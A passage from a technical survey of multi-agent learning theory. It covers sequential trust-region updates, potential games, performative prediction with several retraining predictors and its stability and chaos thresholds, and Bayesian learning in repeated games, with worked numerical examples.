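There is only one state, so the new policies can't lead to different states and the penalty is zero. Therefore, from (0,0), each agent's own guarantee permits a full step to 1, with an expected gain of 1. If both agents take that step, the payoff falls from 1 to 0.

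If both move by d instead, the payoff changes by 2d − 3d². The first term is the sum of what each would gain alone, and the second is the interference. At d = 0.1, the interference reduces a gain of 0.2 by only 0.03. The net gain is largest at d = 1/3, falls to zero at d = 2/3 and becomes a loss of 1 at d = 1.

Small steps prevent the loss but can still end at a poor outcome. The slope of J is 1 − 3q with respect to p and 1 − 3p with respect to q. Two gradient learners that start at (0,0) with the same step size keep p and q equal and approach p = q = 1/3, where both slopes are zero. The payoff there is 4/3, although 2 is available. This point is a Nash equilibrium but a saddle rather than a maximum. If one agent's probability rises by x and the other's falls by x, the payoff rises by 3x², so a slight difference at the start is enough for the agents to escape. With a step size of 0.1, the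 gap between p and q grows by 30% per step, and agents that start at 0.001 and 0 reach the maximum of 2 after 29 steps.

Agents that share one set of parameters never develop such a gap, so 4/3 is the most they can earn in this game. Sharing is common because it simplifies training, but it can reduce the reward much more than it does here. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which an even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. They all receive 1 if the first half choose one number and the second half choose the other, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1, but agents with a shared policy can expect at most 2/2ⁿ, or about 0.002 for ten agents.

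Wen and colleagues address this by checking the proposed changes against each other before any agent adopts them. Each agent has two options, its old policy and its proposed one, and the method estimates G for every combination. It finds a Nash equilibrium of this small game and mixes each agent's old and new policies in the equilibrium proportions. Each agent then improves its response to the mixture.

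For the 0/1 agents at (0,0), the shared reward rises by 1 if one agent changes fully and falls by 1 if both do. The small game has two equilibria in which exactly one agent changes and a third in which each changes with probability 1/3. The third is the same saddle as before. When there are several equilibria, the method picks one at random. Wen and colleagues' theorem about the mixture rules out strict minima but not saddles. The method also requires the agents to know each other's policies during training.

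### Splitting the advantage among the agents

Kuba and colleagues restore monotone improvement with sequential updates. They start from an identity about joint actions. Number the agents from 1 to n, and let Q(a₁, …, aₖ) be the total reward expected in some state if the first k agents take these actions and the rest follow their current policies. From the next step on, everyone follows the current policies. If no actions are fixed, Q is simply the value V of the state. Agent k's share of the advantage is

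A(k) = Q(a₁, …, aₖ) − Q(a₁, …, aₖ₋₁).

The shares add up to Q(a₁, …, aₙ) − V, the advantage of the joint action, because every intermediate term cancels. This holds however the reward depends on the agents' actions. For the joint action (1,1) at (0,0), agent 1's share is 2 − 1 = 1 and agent 2's is 0 − 2 = −2, which add up to −1, the true change. If agent 2 had ignored agent 1's action, it would have calculated a gain of 1.

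In Kuba and colleagues' procedure, the agents update one after another in a random order. Let Gₖ be agent k's estimated share of the gain, given the new policies of the agents before it, and let Dₖ be the largest KL divergence between its own old and new policies at any state. Then

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σ (Gₖ − C·Dₖ), with C = 4Bγ/(1−γ)².

Each agent chooses its new policy to maximise its own term. It can always make the term zero by keeping its old policy, so the sum can't be negative and J never falls. The KL divergences of independent policies add up, so each agent needs to penalise only its own change.

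The table shows the difference for 0/1 agents that start at (0,0) and move their probability by 0.2 in whichever direction raises the payoff, if either does. In the sequential run, agent 1 moves first in every round.

| Round | Simultaneous: (p, q) | Payoff | Sequential: (p, q) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.28 | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.28 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.32 | (0.4, 0) | 1.40 |
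| 3 | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.28 | (0.6, 0) | 1.60 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.32 | (0.8, 0) | 1.80 |
| 5 | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.28 | (1, 0) | 2 |

The two runs diverge in round 2. In the sequential run, agent 1 has moved to 0.4 by the time agent 2 chooses. Since 0.4 is more than 1/3, agent 2 goes back down instead of following agent 1. In the simultaneous run, both agents pass 1/3 together and then turn back.

Kuba and colleagues give an example with continuous actions, in which two agents each pick a number and both receive the product. Each agent draws its number at random with variance 1, and the mean is −0.25 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second. The trust region allows each agent to move its mean by up to 1. If only the first agent moves, raising its mean by 1, the expected payoff rises from −0.06 to 0.19. The same happens if only the second agent moves, lowering its mean by 1. If both make these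 moves at once, the expected payoff falls to −0.56. If they take turns, the second agent raises its mean after the first has done so, and the expected payoff reaches 0.94.

J is bounded, so it converges if it never falls. Kuba and colleagues also prove that every limit point of the joint policies is a Nash equilibrium. Their theorem assumes that every order of the agents has a positive probability in each round, and that every policy gives each action at least some small fixed probability. The policies themselves could still keep moving between several equilibria. The theorem doesn't exclude poor equilibria, so the saddle at (1/3, 1/3) remains a possible end point.

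*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extends the procedure to safety. Each agent has limits on costs that depend on the state and its own actions. Other agents can't raise these costs directly but can raise them later by changing the state, as when a car that runs a red light causes traffic that endangers pedestrians. The bound on each cost therefore includes a penalty for the change in every agent's policy. If the agents' first policies respect the limits and every update leaves enough room for these penalties, all later policies respect the limits too, and the reward never falls. This condition is sufficient for combining individually safe updates, but only if the agents change their policies and not the limits.

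### One batch of data for all agents

Agents that take turns need to know the advantages at the moment they update. Collecting new data after every update would make each turn an ordinary single-agent problem, but with n agents it takes n times as much data. Kuba and colleagues' two practical algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, instead use one batch per round, collected before any agent updates.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters*, showed that this loses part of the guarantee. When agent i updates, the agents before it have already changed, but the advantages in the batch still belong to the old joint policy. The bound on the error then includes the term

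2B(α₁ + … + αᵢ₋₁)/(1−γ),

which agent i can't reduce by taking a smaller step. With γ = 0.99, B = 1 and four earlier agents that each changed by 0.01, it equals 8. Agent i's update may therefore undo some of what the others have gained. A guarantee for the whole round survives, because the errors of all the agents can still be bounded together, but no individual update is certain to help.

Wang and colleagues correct the batch before each agent's turn. Their method, A2PO, gives less weight to the later steps of a recorded run if the updated policies were less likely to take the recorded actions. The error for agent i is then at most

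4Bγ·αᵢ(α₁ + … + αᵢ)/(1−γ)² + ξᵢ/(1−γ).

The agent can make the first part arbitrarily small by taking a smaller step. The second part depends on ξᵢ, the largest error that remains after the correction, and doesn't shrink with the step. Wang and colleagues argue that ξᵢ becomes small as the agents' value estimates improve. But with γ = 0.99, even an error of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound, so monotone improvement depends on a very accurate correction.

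The bounds they list also show how much the order of updates matters. The table gives the total penalty, as a multiple of one agent's penalty, for a round in which every agent makes the same small change.

| Scheme | 2 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| In turn, with new data before each update | 2 | 10 |
| In turn, with one corrected batch (plus the remaining error) | 3 | 55 |
| In turn with one uncorrected batch, or simultaneous | 4 | 100 |

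Benchmark evidence is mixed, and all of it comes from practical algorithms that only approximate the procedures in the theorems. Kuba and colleagues tested simulated robots in which each agent controls one part of the body. On every task, HATRPO and HAPPO outperformed three other methods, including MAPPO, in which all agents take PPO steps simultaneously. The lead of HATRPO and HAPPO grew with the number of agents. HATRPO also beat HAPPO on almost every task, and Kuba and colleagues attribute this to HATRPO's stricter limit on step size, which is closer to the theory. On three maps of the game StarCraft II, every method they compared won all its battles, so the test was too easy to show any difference between them.

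On nine StarCraft maps, Wang and colleagues found overall win rates of 96.9% for A2PO, 88.7% for MAPPO and 81.9% for HAPPO. On one map, HAPPO's win rate was 37.5%, compared with 82.8% for MAPPO. HAPPO may have done worse because the agents shared parameters in this test, so an update for one agent also changed the others, a case Kuba and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover.

In simulated five-a-side football, where the agents had separate parameters, HAPPO averaged 2.7 goals, MAPPO 2.0 and A2PO 9.0. Adding the correction to HAPPO also improved it considerably, while a similar correction did not generally improve simultaneous methods. This suggests that the outdated advantages were a weakness of HAPPO, though A2PO also limits steps and orders the agents differently.

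### Different payoffs with one potential

Agents with different payoffs can still have a potential function. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. In an exact potential game, whenever one agent alone changes its choice, a single function Φ of all the agents' choices changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Equivalently, each agent's payoff equals Φ plus a term that depends only on the other agents' choices.

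Route choice is a standard example. Suppose two drivers choose between road A, which takes each user as many minutes as it has users, and road B, which always takes 2.1 minutes. For each road, let c(k) be the travel time when it has k users, and add up c(1), c(2) and so on up to its current number of users. Let Φ be minus the total for both roads. A driver who switches roads removes the last term of one sum, which is the driver's old travel time, and adds the new travel time to the other. Robert Rosenthal found this construction for all such congestion games in 1973, and Monderer and Shapley proved that every exact potential game is equivalent to a congestion game.

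As with a shared payoff, agents who have finitely many choices, take turns and move only when they gain must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium. But Φ may rise while the group does worse. With one driver on each road, the total travel time is 1 + 2.1 = 3.1 minutes. The driver on road B can save 0.1 minutes by switching to road A, which raises Φ from −3.1 to −3. Each driver then takes 2 minutes, for a total of 4. This joint choice is a global maximum of Φ, but it is not the best outcome for the drivers.

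Agents in a potential game can also update simultaneously if their steps are small. Each agent's payoff differs from Φ only by a term that doesn't depend on its own choice, so the payoff and Φ have the same gradient in that agent's parameters. When all agents take a gradient step at once, the group takes one gradient step on Φ, even though no agent needs to know that Φ exists.

Suppose the slope of Φ changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and every agent uses a step size of 1/L. If no parameter runs into a limit, each joint step raises Φ by at least the squared length of the slope divided by 2L. If Φ can never exceed some value Φmax, all these gains together are at most Φmax − Φ(start). Within T steps, the length of the slope must therefore have fallen to

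√(2L(Φmax − Φ(start))/T)

or less at least once. Without an upper bound, Φ could go on rising by large amounts forever, as it does for the pair of numbers with a = b = 1.2. For the 0/1 agents L is 3, and one step of size 1/3 takes them from (0,0) straight to the saddle. The bound holds exactly in this case, since the payoff rises by 1/3 and the squared length of the slope, 2, divided by 2L is also 1/3.

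### Potential games with many states

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to agents whose actions also influence future states. In a Markov potential game, whenever one agent changes its policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected total reward.

A game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if the agents play a potential game in every state. Within a state, an agent can't affect the part of its payoff that depends only on the others. But that part may be larger in some states than in others, and the agent's actions may help determine the next state. The agent then has an incentive to steer towards certain states, and there may be no common potential that captures this incentive. Leonardos and colleagues prove that potential games in every state are enough if actions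 don't influence future states. Conversely, some Markov potential games contain states in which the agents' immediate interests are directly opposed.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that simultaneous, independent policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in any Markov potential game with finitely many states and actions. By the argument about the slope of Φ, the agents reach a point where Φ is nearly flat. The proof then uses the fact that, while the other agents stay fixed, any policy at which an agent's slope is zero is optimal for that agent. Where Φ is flat, the slope is zero for every agent, so each agent is playing a best response. Fazel and colleagues relied on a similar link between zero slope and optimality for a single controller.

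Later work found faster methods. The table shows how the required effort grows as ε shrinks, where ε is the most that any agent can still gain by changing alone.

| Work | Exact slopes: number of steps | Slopes estimated from samples |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues (2021) | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ |
| Ding and colleagues (2022) | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁵ |
| Sun and colleagues (2023) | 1/ε | – |

In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) give a bound for exact gradients that doesn't depend explicitly on the number of states. They also identify independent methods that converge in both zero-sum and cooperative Markov games, without the players having to know which kind they are playing.

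*Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. Under some technical assumptions, the method converges at a rate of the same order as for a single agent. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) had already proved that the policies themselves converge to an equilibrium under this method if the step size is small enough.

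These rates leave out constants that depend on the game. Even so, the number of samples in the first bound is on the order of a trillion for ε = 0.01, so results for exact slopes are a poor guide to how long learning from experience takes.

None of these theorems guarantees the best equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues note that different Nash equilibria of the same game can give an agent different total rewards, and which one independent learners reach may depend on where they start. The earlier variant of the 0/1 game with a trap at (0,0) pays 1 there, 2 at (1,1) and nothing otherwise, so the expected payoff is 1 − p − q + 3pq. Gradient learners with very small steps go to (1,1) if p + q starts above 2/3, and to (0,0) if it starts below.

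If p and q start at independent random values between 0 and 1, the agents therefore end with half the best payoff in 2/9 of cases, or about 22%. Unlike the saddle, (0,0) is a local maximum, so the agents return to it after a slight disturbance. To escape, they would have to raise their probabilities to more than 1/3 on average, and the payoff falls at first if they raise them together in small steps.

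## Predictors retrained on data they all influence

Agents in a game respond directly to each other's choices, but agents can also interfere with each other through the data they learn from. If several navigation apps predict light traffic on a road, drivers go there and the traffic gets heavier. Each app then trains its next model on traffic data that all the apps have influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, give traffic forecasts as an example of self-negating predictions. Other predictions are self-fulfilling. If a site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to click on it.

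### One predictor

Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that result when the model is in use. Retraining chooses the model that would have had the lowest average loss on the data its predecessor produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ(t)).

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that if an outcome between 0 and 1 depends continuously on a published forecast, some forecast will come true.

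Retraining may still fail to find that forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a unique stable model if εβ/γ < 1, where the constants are:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data. If two models differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most εd. The difference between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.
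- β, the smoothness of the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β when a data point or θ moves by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. The slope rises by at least γ for each unit that θ moves, so the loss curves upwards everywhere.

The proof tracks how a change in the current model affects the retrained one. If the current model moves by d, the data shift by at most εd, and the slope of the average loss shifts by at most βεd. Since the slope rises at a rate of at least γ, the loss's minimum, which is the retrained model, moves by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most βε/γ.

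Retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions doesn't hold. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. No forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Real data can have such jumps. For example, some schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

A stable model also need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a forecast moves the probability of an event towards the forecast value. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is 0.75, and the event then has probability 0.75. A forecast of 0.83 has a lower expected squared error, even though it raises the probability to only 0.77, because the event becomes easier to predict. Retraining doesn't find this forecast because it treats the data as fixed.

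### A growing number of predictors

Now suppose that n predictors each publish a forecast of the same number, and that the outcome is

y = m + e(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the forecasts, m is what would happen without them, and e is the influence of each. Every predictor refits to the last outcome, so its next forecast is simply y.

If all the forecasts but one stay fixed and add up to S, the remaining predictor repeatedly replaces its forecast x with m + eS + ex. With e = 0.3, its distance from the stable forecast (m + eS)/0.7 shrinks by 70% per round, whatever S is. Each predictor's guarantee of convergence therefore depends on the other forecasts staying fixed.

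If all of them retrain simultaneously, they have the same forecast x after one round, and each later round changes x to m + nex. Each of these rounds multiplies the distance from the stable forecast, m/(1 − ne), by ne. The group therefore settles only if ne < 1, unless it starts exactly at the stable forecast. The requirement that ne < 1 is an instance of the small-gain condition. The table shows the forecasts for e = 0.3 and m = 1, starting from 0.

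| Round | 1 predictor | 2 predictors | 3 predictors | 4 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 2.31 | 4.10 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.48 | 6.51 | 25.96 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 8.78 | 186.69 |
| Limit | 1.43 | 2.50 | 10 | none |

Adding a third predictor raises the stable forecast from 2.5m to 10m, and adding a fourth makes the forecasts diverge. A group close to the threshold for divergence is also sensitive to errors. If three predictors each make the same constant error when they refit, their forecasts end up off by ten times that error.

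For four predictors there is still one forecast that would come true, −5m, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it. Retraining the predictors one at a time doesn't help. If m is positive and the forecasts start at 0, they can only rise, whatever the order of updates, so they never reach −5m.

Fitting each forecast to the average of all past outcomes doesn't change whether the group settles, but it slows the process greatly. Four predictors still move away from −5m, but the distance doubles only when the total number of rounds has grown 32-fold. Three still settle towards 10m, but the distance halves only when the total has grown about 1,000-fold. Records of the two groups could therefore look similar for a long time.

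### Conditions for several predictors

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, gave a general condition for several predictors. Let ε(i) measure how far predictor i's data shift when the joint state of all the models moves by one unit, and let β(i) and γ(i) describe predictor i's loss as before. If each loss depends only on the predictor's own model and data, simultaneous retraining converges to a unique stable joint state when

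√(Σ (ε(i)β(i)/γ(i))²) < 1,

where the sum runs over all predictors. In the linear example with loss (x − y)²/2, β(i) and γ(i) are 1. Moving every forecast by d changes the outcome by ned and moves the joint state by d√n, so ε(i) is e√n. The left side of the condition is then exactly ne.

A full refit in every round may be impractical, so Narang and colleagues also study predictors that take one gradient step per round. For one particular step size, their theorem requires the left side to be below about 0.29. A single predictor with e = 0.3 narrowly misses this bound but still settles, because in this example a step of that size is the same as a full refit. When the steps use sampled data and are small enough, a left side below 1 is again sufficient for the predictors to settle, apart from a remaining error caused by sampling noise.

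The predictors' stable joint state is not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. Each model is the best one for the current data, but a predictor that accounted for its own influence on the data might do better with a different model.

The condition can also be much stricter than necessary. Suppose one of four predictors has an influence of 0.8 and the other three have none. The influential one settles by itself, and the others then fit a constant outcome. But the data of all four depend on the influential predictor, so the left side of the condition is √(4 × 0.8²) = 1.6, which is too large to satisfy it.

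Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, avoid this with a matrix of gains, as the small-gain theorem does for more than two parts. The gain from predictor j to predictor i is a(i, j)/γ(i), where a(i, j) is the most that the slope of predictor i's average loss can change when predictor j's model moves by one unit. Here too, a spectral radius below 1 ensures convergence. In the example with one influential predictor, the spectral radius is 0.8. For ten predictors in a ring, each influencing only the next, with strength 0.9, it is 0.9, while the condition of Narang and colleagues gives about 2.8.

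Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that designers can also lower the entries of the matrix by penalising models for moving away from a fixed reference. However, this changes where the predictors settle. In the linear example, adding a penalty of 0.15x² to each loss lowers the factor for four predictors from 1.2 to 1.2/1.3, or about 0.92. The forecasts then settle at 10m, but the outcome is 13m.

As with the small-gain theorem, a system that fails this test may still converge. But Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no general guarantee can extend beyond a spectral radius of 1. For every δ up to 1, they construct systems with spectral radius 1 + δ in which any learning method has an excess loss that grows in proportion to time, for up to 1/(2δ) rounds. The learners are given everything about the system except the sign of one number. Their observations are too noisy to reveal the sign quickly, and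 the stable states for the two signs are far apart.

The four predictors with e = 0.3 form such a system if they don't know whether m is positive or negative. Since δ is 0.2, the bound covers only the first two rounds. The construction also requires noise with a standard deviation nearly 13 times the size of m. With more time, the predictors could estimate m and forecast −5m. The result therefore limits what can be guaranteed over short periods, but doesn't prove that groups above the threshold can never settle.

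### From stability to chaos

Self-negating forecasts can fail to settle in a different way. In Piliouras and Yu (2022), *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, n predictors estimate an outcome from several observed features, such as economic indicators. Predictor i gives feature k a weight θ(i, k). Its weights can't be negative and add up to 1, and its forecast is the weighted sum of the features. The outcome is

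y = Σ [θ₀(k) − Σ λ(i)θ(i, k)] · z(k) + noise,

where z(k) is the value of feature k, the outer sum runs over features and the inner one over predictors. The number θ₀(k) is the weight the feature would have without any forecasts, and λ(i) > 0 is the influence of predictor i. In a financial market, λ(i) could be the capital that a fund invests according to its forecast. The minus sign means that forecasts push the outcome the other way.

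In each round, every predictor i updates its weights using a form of Hedge. It multiplies each weight k by exp(−η(i)g(i, k)), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here η(i) is the predictor's learning rate, and g(i, k) is the slope of its mean squared error with respect to weight k, on the data that the current models produce.

The system has a unique stable joint state if no feature is a linear combination of the others. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, in this model the stable state also minimises the predictors' total loss. This state is the lowest point of a function whose slope for each weight is λ(i)g(i, k). When steps are small, the negative of that function acts as a potential function. Piliouras and Yu prove that the predictors converge to the stable state if their learning rates are below some threshold and no rate is more than a fixed multiple of another.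 The proof also requires every starting weight to be positive, and it needs two technical conditions on the points where the rule leaves the weights unchanged.

The threshold depends on the collective influence L, the sum of all the λ(i). Suppose there are two features and all predictors start with the same weights and use the same learning rate η. They then remain identical, and their weight p on the first feature follows

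p ← p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(α(p − b))).

In the example that Piliouras and Yu simulate, the stable weight b is 0.7 and α is 20η(1 + L). Near 0.7, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1 − 0.21α, so deviations shrink only if α is below about 9.5.

The table applies the formula with η = 0.05 and an influence of 1 for each predictor, so L is the number of predictors. Each predictor would converge if all the others stayed fixed.

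| Round | 5 predictors | 10 predictors | 14 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Five predictors settle within a few rounds. Ten come close to 0.7, then move away and end up alternating between about 0.5 and 0.9. Fourteen keep jumping across 0.7 by irregular amounts. If the fourteen start at 0.21 instead of 0.20, their weight after nine rounds is 0.45 instead of 0.59.

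Piliouras and Yu use Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke's definition of chaos. A process is chaotic in this sense if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that, for any two of them, the distance between the two runs keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero but also keeps rising above some positive amount.

They prove that for any common learning rate, however small, two-feature systems become chaotic once L is large enough, provided that the features aren't too strongly correlated. The proof finds a cycle of length three, which by a theorem of Li and Yorke implies chaos and cycles of every length. It leaves out the symmetric case in which the stable weight tends to exactly 1/2. This definition of chaos doesn't require most starting points to be in the chaotic set, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a typical run is irregular.

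Piliouras and Yu's simulations, which ran for 100 rounds from p = 0.2, provide some evidence about typical runs. With L = 14 and η = 0.05, the weight and the loss fluctuated irregularly. But for small enough learning rates, the weight settled at 0.7. The results were similar when the predictors estimated their slopes from 10 or 100 samples per round.

Because α depends on η(1 + L), predictors could prevent this by lowering their learning rates as the group grows. But to choose a safe fixed rate, each predictor needs to know how much influence the others have. A rate that falls towards zero over time would eventually be low enough for any fixed group.

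### Mixtures of models

In this example, the average of the weights converges to 0.7 even when the weights never settle. But the ten predictors' mean squared error is about 19% higher while they alternate than it would be if they all stayed at 0.7. Each predictor also has positive regret, because always using 0.7 on the same data would have lowered its error by about 3%.

Suppose that all predictors use no-regret methods and their losses are bounded. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that a mixture which picks one of the first T rounds at random, and uses every predictor's model from that round, becomes stable as T grows. In a stable mixture, no predictor could lower its average loss on the data the mixture produces by switching to any single fixed model. The result holds for any number of predictors, however strong or abrupt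 their influence is.

The same argument shows that no-regret players approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but here it needs an added step for sampling error. A predictor sees only a sample of the data its model produces, but it chooses the model before the sample is drawn, so the errors average out to zero.

A mixture can be stable even if no single model is. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and the predictor forecasts the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, it forecasts 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, while the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0. The forecasts approach 1/2, and no fixed forecast would have done better than 1/2 in the long run because half the outcomes are 1.

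Mixtures also avoid a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that finding a single stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed amount.

But predictors can be stable in this sense and still make large errors. The theorem doesn't cover the four diverging predictors, because their losses are unbounded. If their forecasts are capped at 100m, they reach the cap after 17 rounds of refitting to the last outcome, and the outcome is then 121m. The closest forecast they can make is still 100m, so further refitting doesn't change them, and every forecast stays 21m too low.

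## Bayesian agents that must learn about each other

The predictors in the previous section treated their data as fixed, although the data changed whenever any of them retrained. A Bayesian agent can instead try to predict the other agents' learning as well. It starts with a class of possible environments, gives each one a prior probability, and updates these probabilities from what it observes. Its predictions become accurate even if the others never stop learning, as long as the class contains an environment that describes how they learn. But if the others are Bayesian agents too, their reasoning may be too complicated to belong to the class.

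### The guarantee for one Bayesian agent

Let w(ν) be the prior probability of environment ν. The agent forecasts with a mixture ξ, the average of all the environments' forecasts weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose the true environment μ has positive prior probability. Then for every sequence x of observations, given the agent's actions,

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)·μ(x),

because the right side is one term of the mixture and no term is negative. If w(μ) is 1/1000, for example, the true environment can never make the observations more than 1,000 times as probable as the agent's forecasts did. If the forecasts stayed wrong by some fixed amount, this ratio would grow without limit, so the errors have to shrink.

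*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on a stronger result from David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. They proved in 1962 that, with probability 1, the agent's forecast of the whole future converges to the true distribution, meaning that the largest error in the probability of any future event goes to zero.

The environment doesn't have to follow fixed rules. An agent that rewrites its own code still amounts to a single rule that maps histories to actions, so self-modification by the others is no obstacle in itself. The guarantee holds when the others change, but only if they change in ways that the agent's prior allows for, so it is neither conditional nor unconditional in the earlier sense. It also covers only forecasts of what follows the agent's actual behaviour, so the agent may stay wrong about actions it never tries.

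### Equilibrium when the premise holds

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, applied this guarantee to agents who play the same game infinitely many times. Each agent knows its own payoffs and chooses a strategy that is a best response to its prior beliefs about the others' strategies. A strategy gives an action, or probabilities for the actions, after every possible history, so it includes how the agent learns. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others actually use. If every agent's prior contains a grain of truth, then for any ε > 0, play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone.

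The proof first uses the Bayesian guarantee to show that forecasts become accurate. A best response to the prior remains a best response to the updated beliefs, so each agent ends up optimising against nearly correct forecasts. Agents can still be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer therefore alter the strategies at those unreached points to fit the beliefs, which gives an equilibrium with approximately the same course of play.

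Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent's prior covers only strategies that cooperate until round t, or until the other agent defects, and defect from then on, for any t from zero to infinity. The best response to such a prior is to cooperate until the other agent's defection seems close and likely enough, and then to defect. This response is itself one of the strategies covered, so both priors contain a grain of truth. Depending on the priors, the agents cooperate forever or eventually defect forever.

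The family leaves out tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last action. If the priors include tit-for-tat, the best response no longer belongs to the family. Meulemans and colleagues point out that adding this best response to the family changes the other agent's beliefs and so its best response, which may again be missing from the first agent's prior. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

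### Nachbar's conflict between prediction and optimisation

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that many natural classes can't meet this requirement. Nachbar's 1996 draft uses the game of matching pennies to illustrate the problem. Each agent shows heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if their choices match and loses 1 otherwise. Each agent's prior covers three strategies: always heads, always tails, and tossing a fair coin in every round.

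Suppose both agents assign these strategies probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. None of the three strategies reacts to the opponent, so neither agent expects its choice to influence later rounds, and each picks the better action for the current round. An indifferent agent repeats its last action. Each forecast in the table is the probability that an agent assigns to the other playing heads.

| Round | First agent's forecast | First agent plays | Second agent's forecast | Second agent plays |
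|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | heads | 0.55 | tails |
| 2 | 0.28 | tails | 0.77 | tails |
| 3 | 0.19 | tails | 0.50 | tails |
| 4 | 0.12 | tails | 0.50 | tails |
| 5 | 0.07 | tails | 0.50 | tails |

After round 2 the second agent has seen both heads and tails, which rules out the two constant strategies, so it becomes certain that the first agent is tossing a fair coin. In fact the first agent plays tails forever and wins every round, while the second could win every round by switching to heads. The second agent never discovers its mistake, because a fair coin can produce any sequence and the agent's prior contains no other strategy that fits what it has seen.

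A larger class of strategies doesn't solve the problem if it is what Nachbar calls neutral. Roughly, a neutral class doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats all agents alike and all actions alike, includes trivial variants of its strategies, and contains at least one deterministic version of each randomised strategy. For any deterministic strategy s of the first agent in matching pennies, the second agent has a strategy s′ that beats it in every round. If s is in the first agent's class, neutrality guarantees that the second agent's class contains such an s′. If the first agent could learn to predict s′ while playing s, it would expect to do better by responding to what it learns, so s can't be its best response. A randomised strategy doesn't help, because it is a best response only if its deterministic versions are too.

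If an agent can learn to predict every strategy in the class, its best response therefore lies outside the class. Expanding the class from strategies that remember ten rounds to all computable strategies only makes the best response more complicated. Including every possible strategy also fails, because for any forecasting rule some opponent always takes the action the rule considers less likely, so the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

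In matching pennies, this conflict arises however patient the agents are. Nachbar proves that it also arises in other games if the agents are sufficiently impatient and neither has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative). The theorem shows that caution in choosing a prior is not enough to prevent learning from failing, but it doesn't show that failure is certain or even likely. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that agents only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the class. This weaker requirement can be met in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

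### Unknown payoffs

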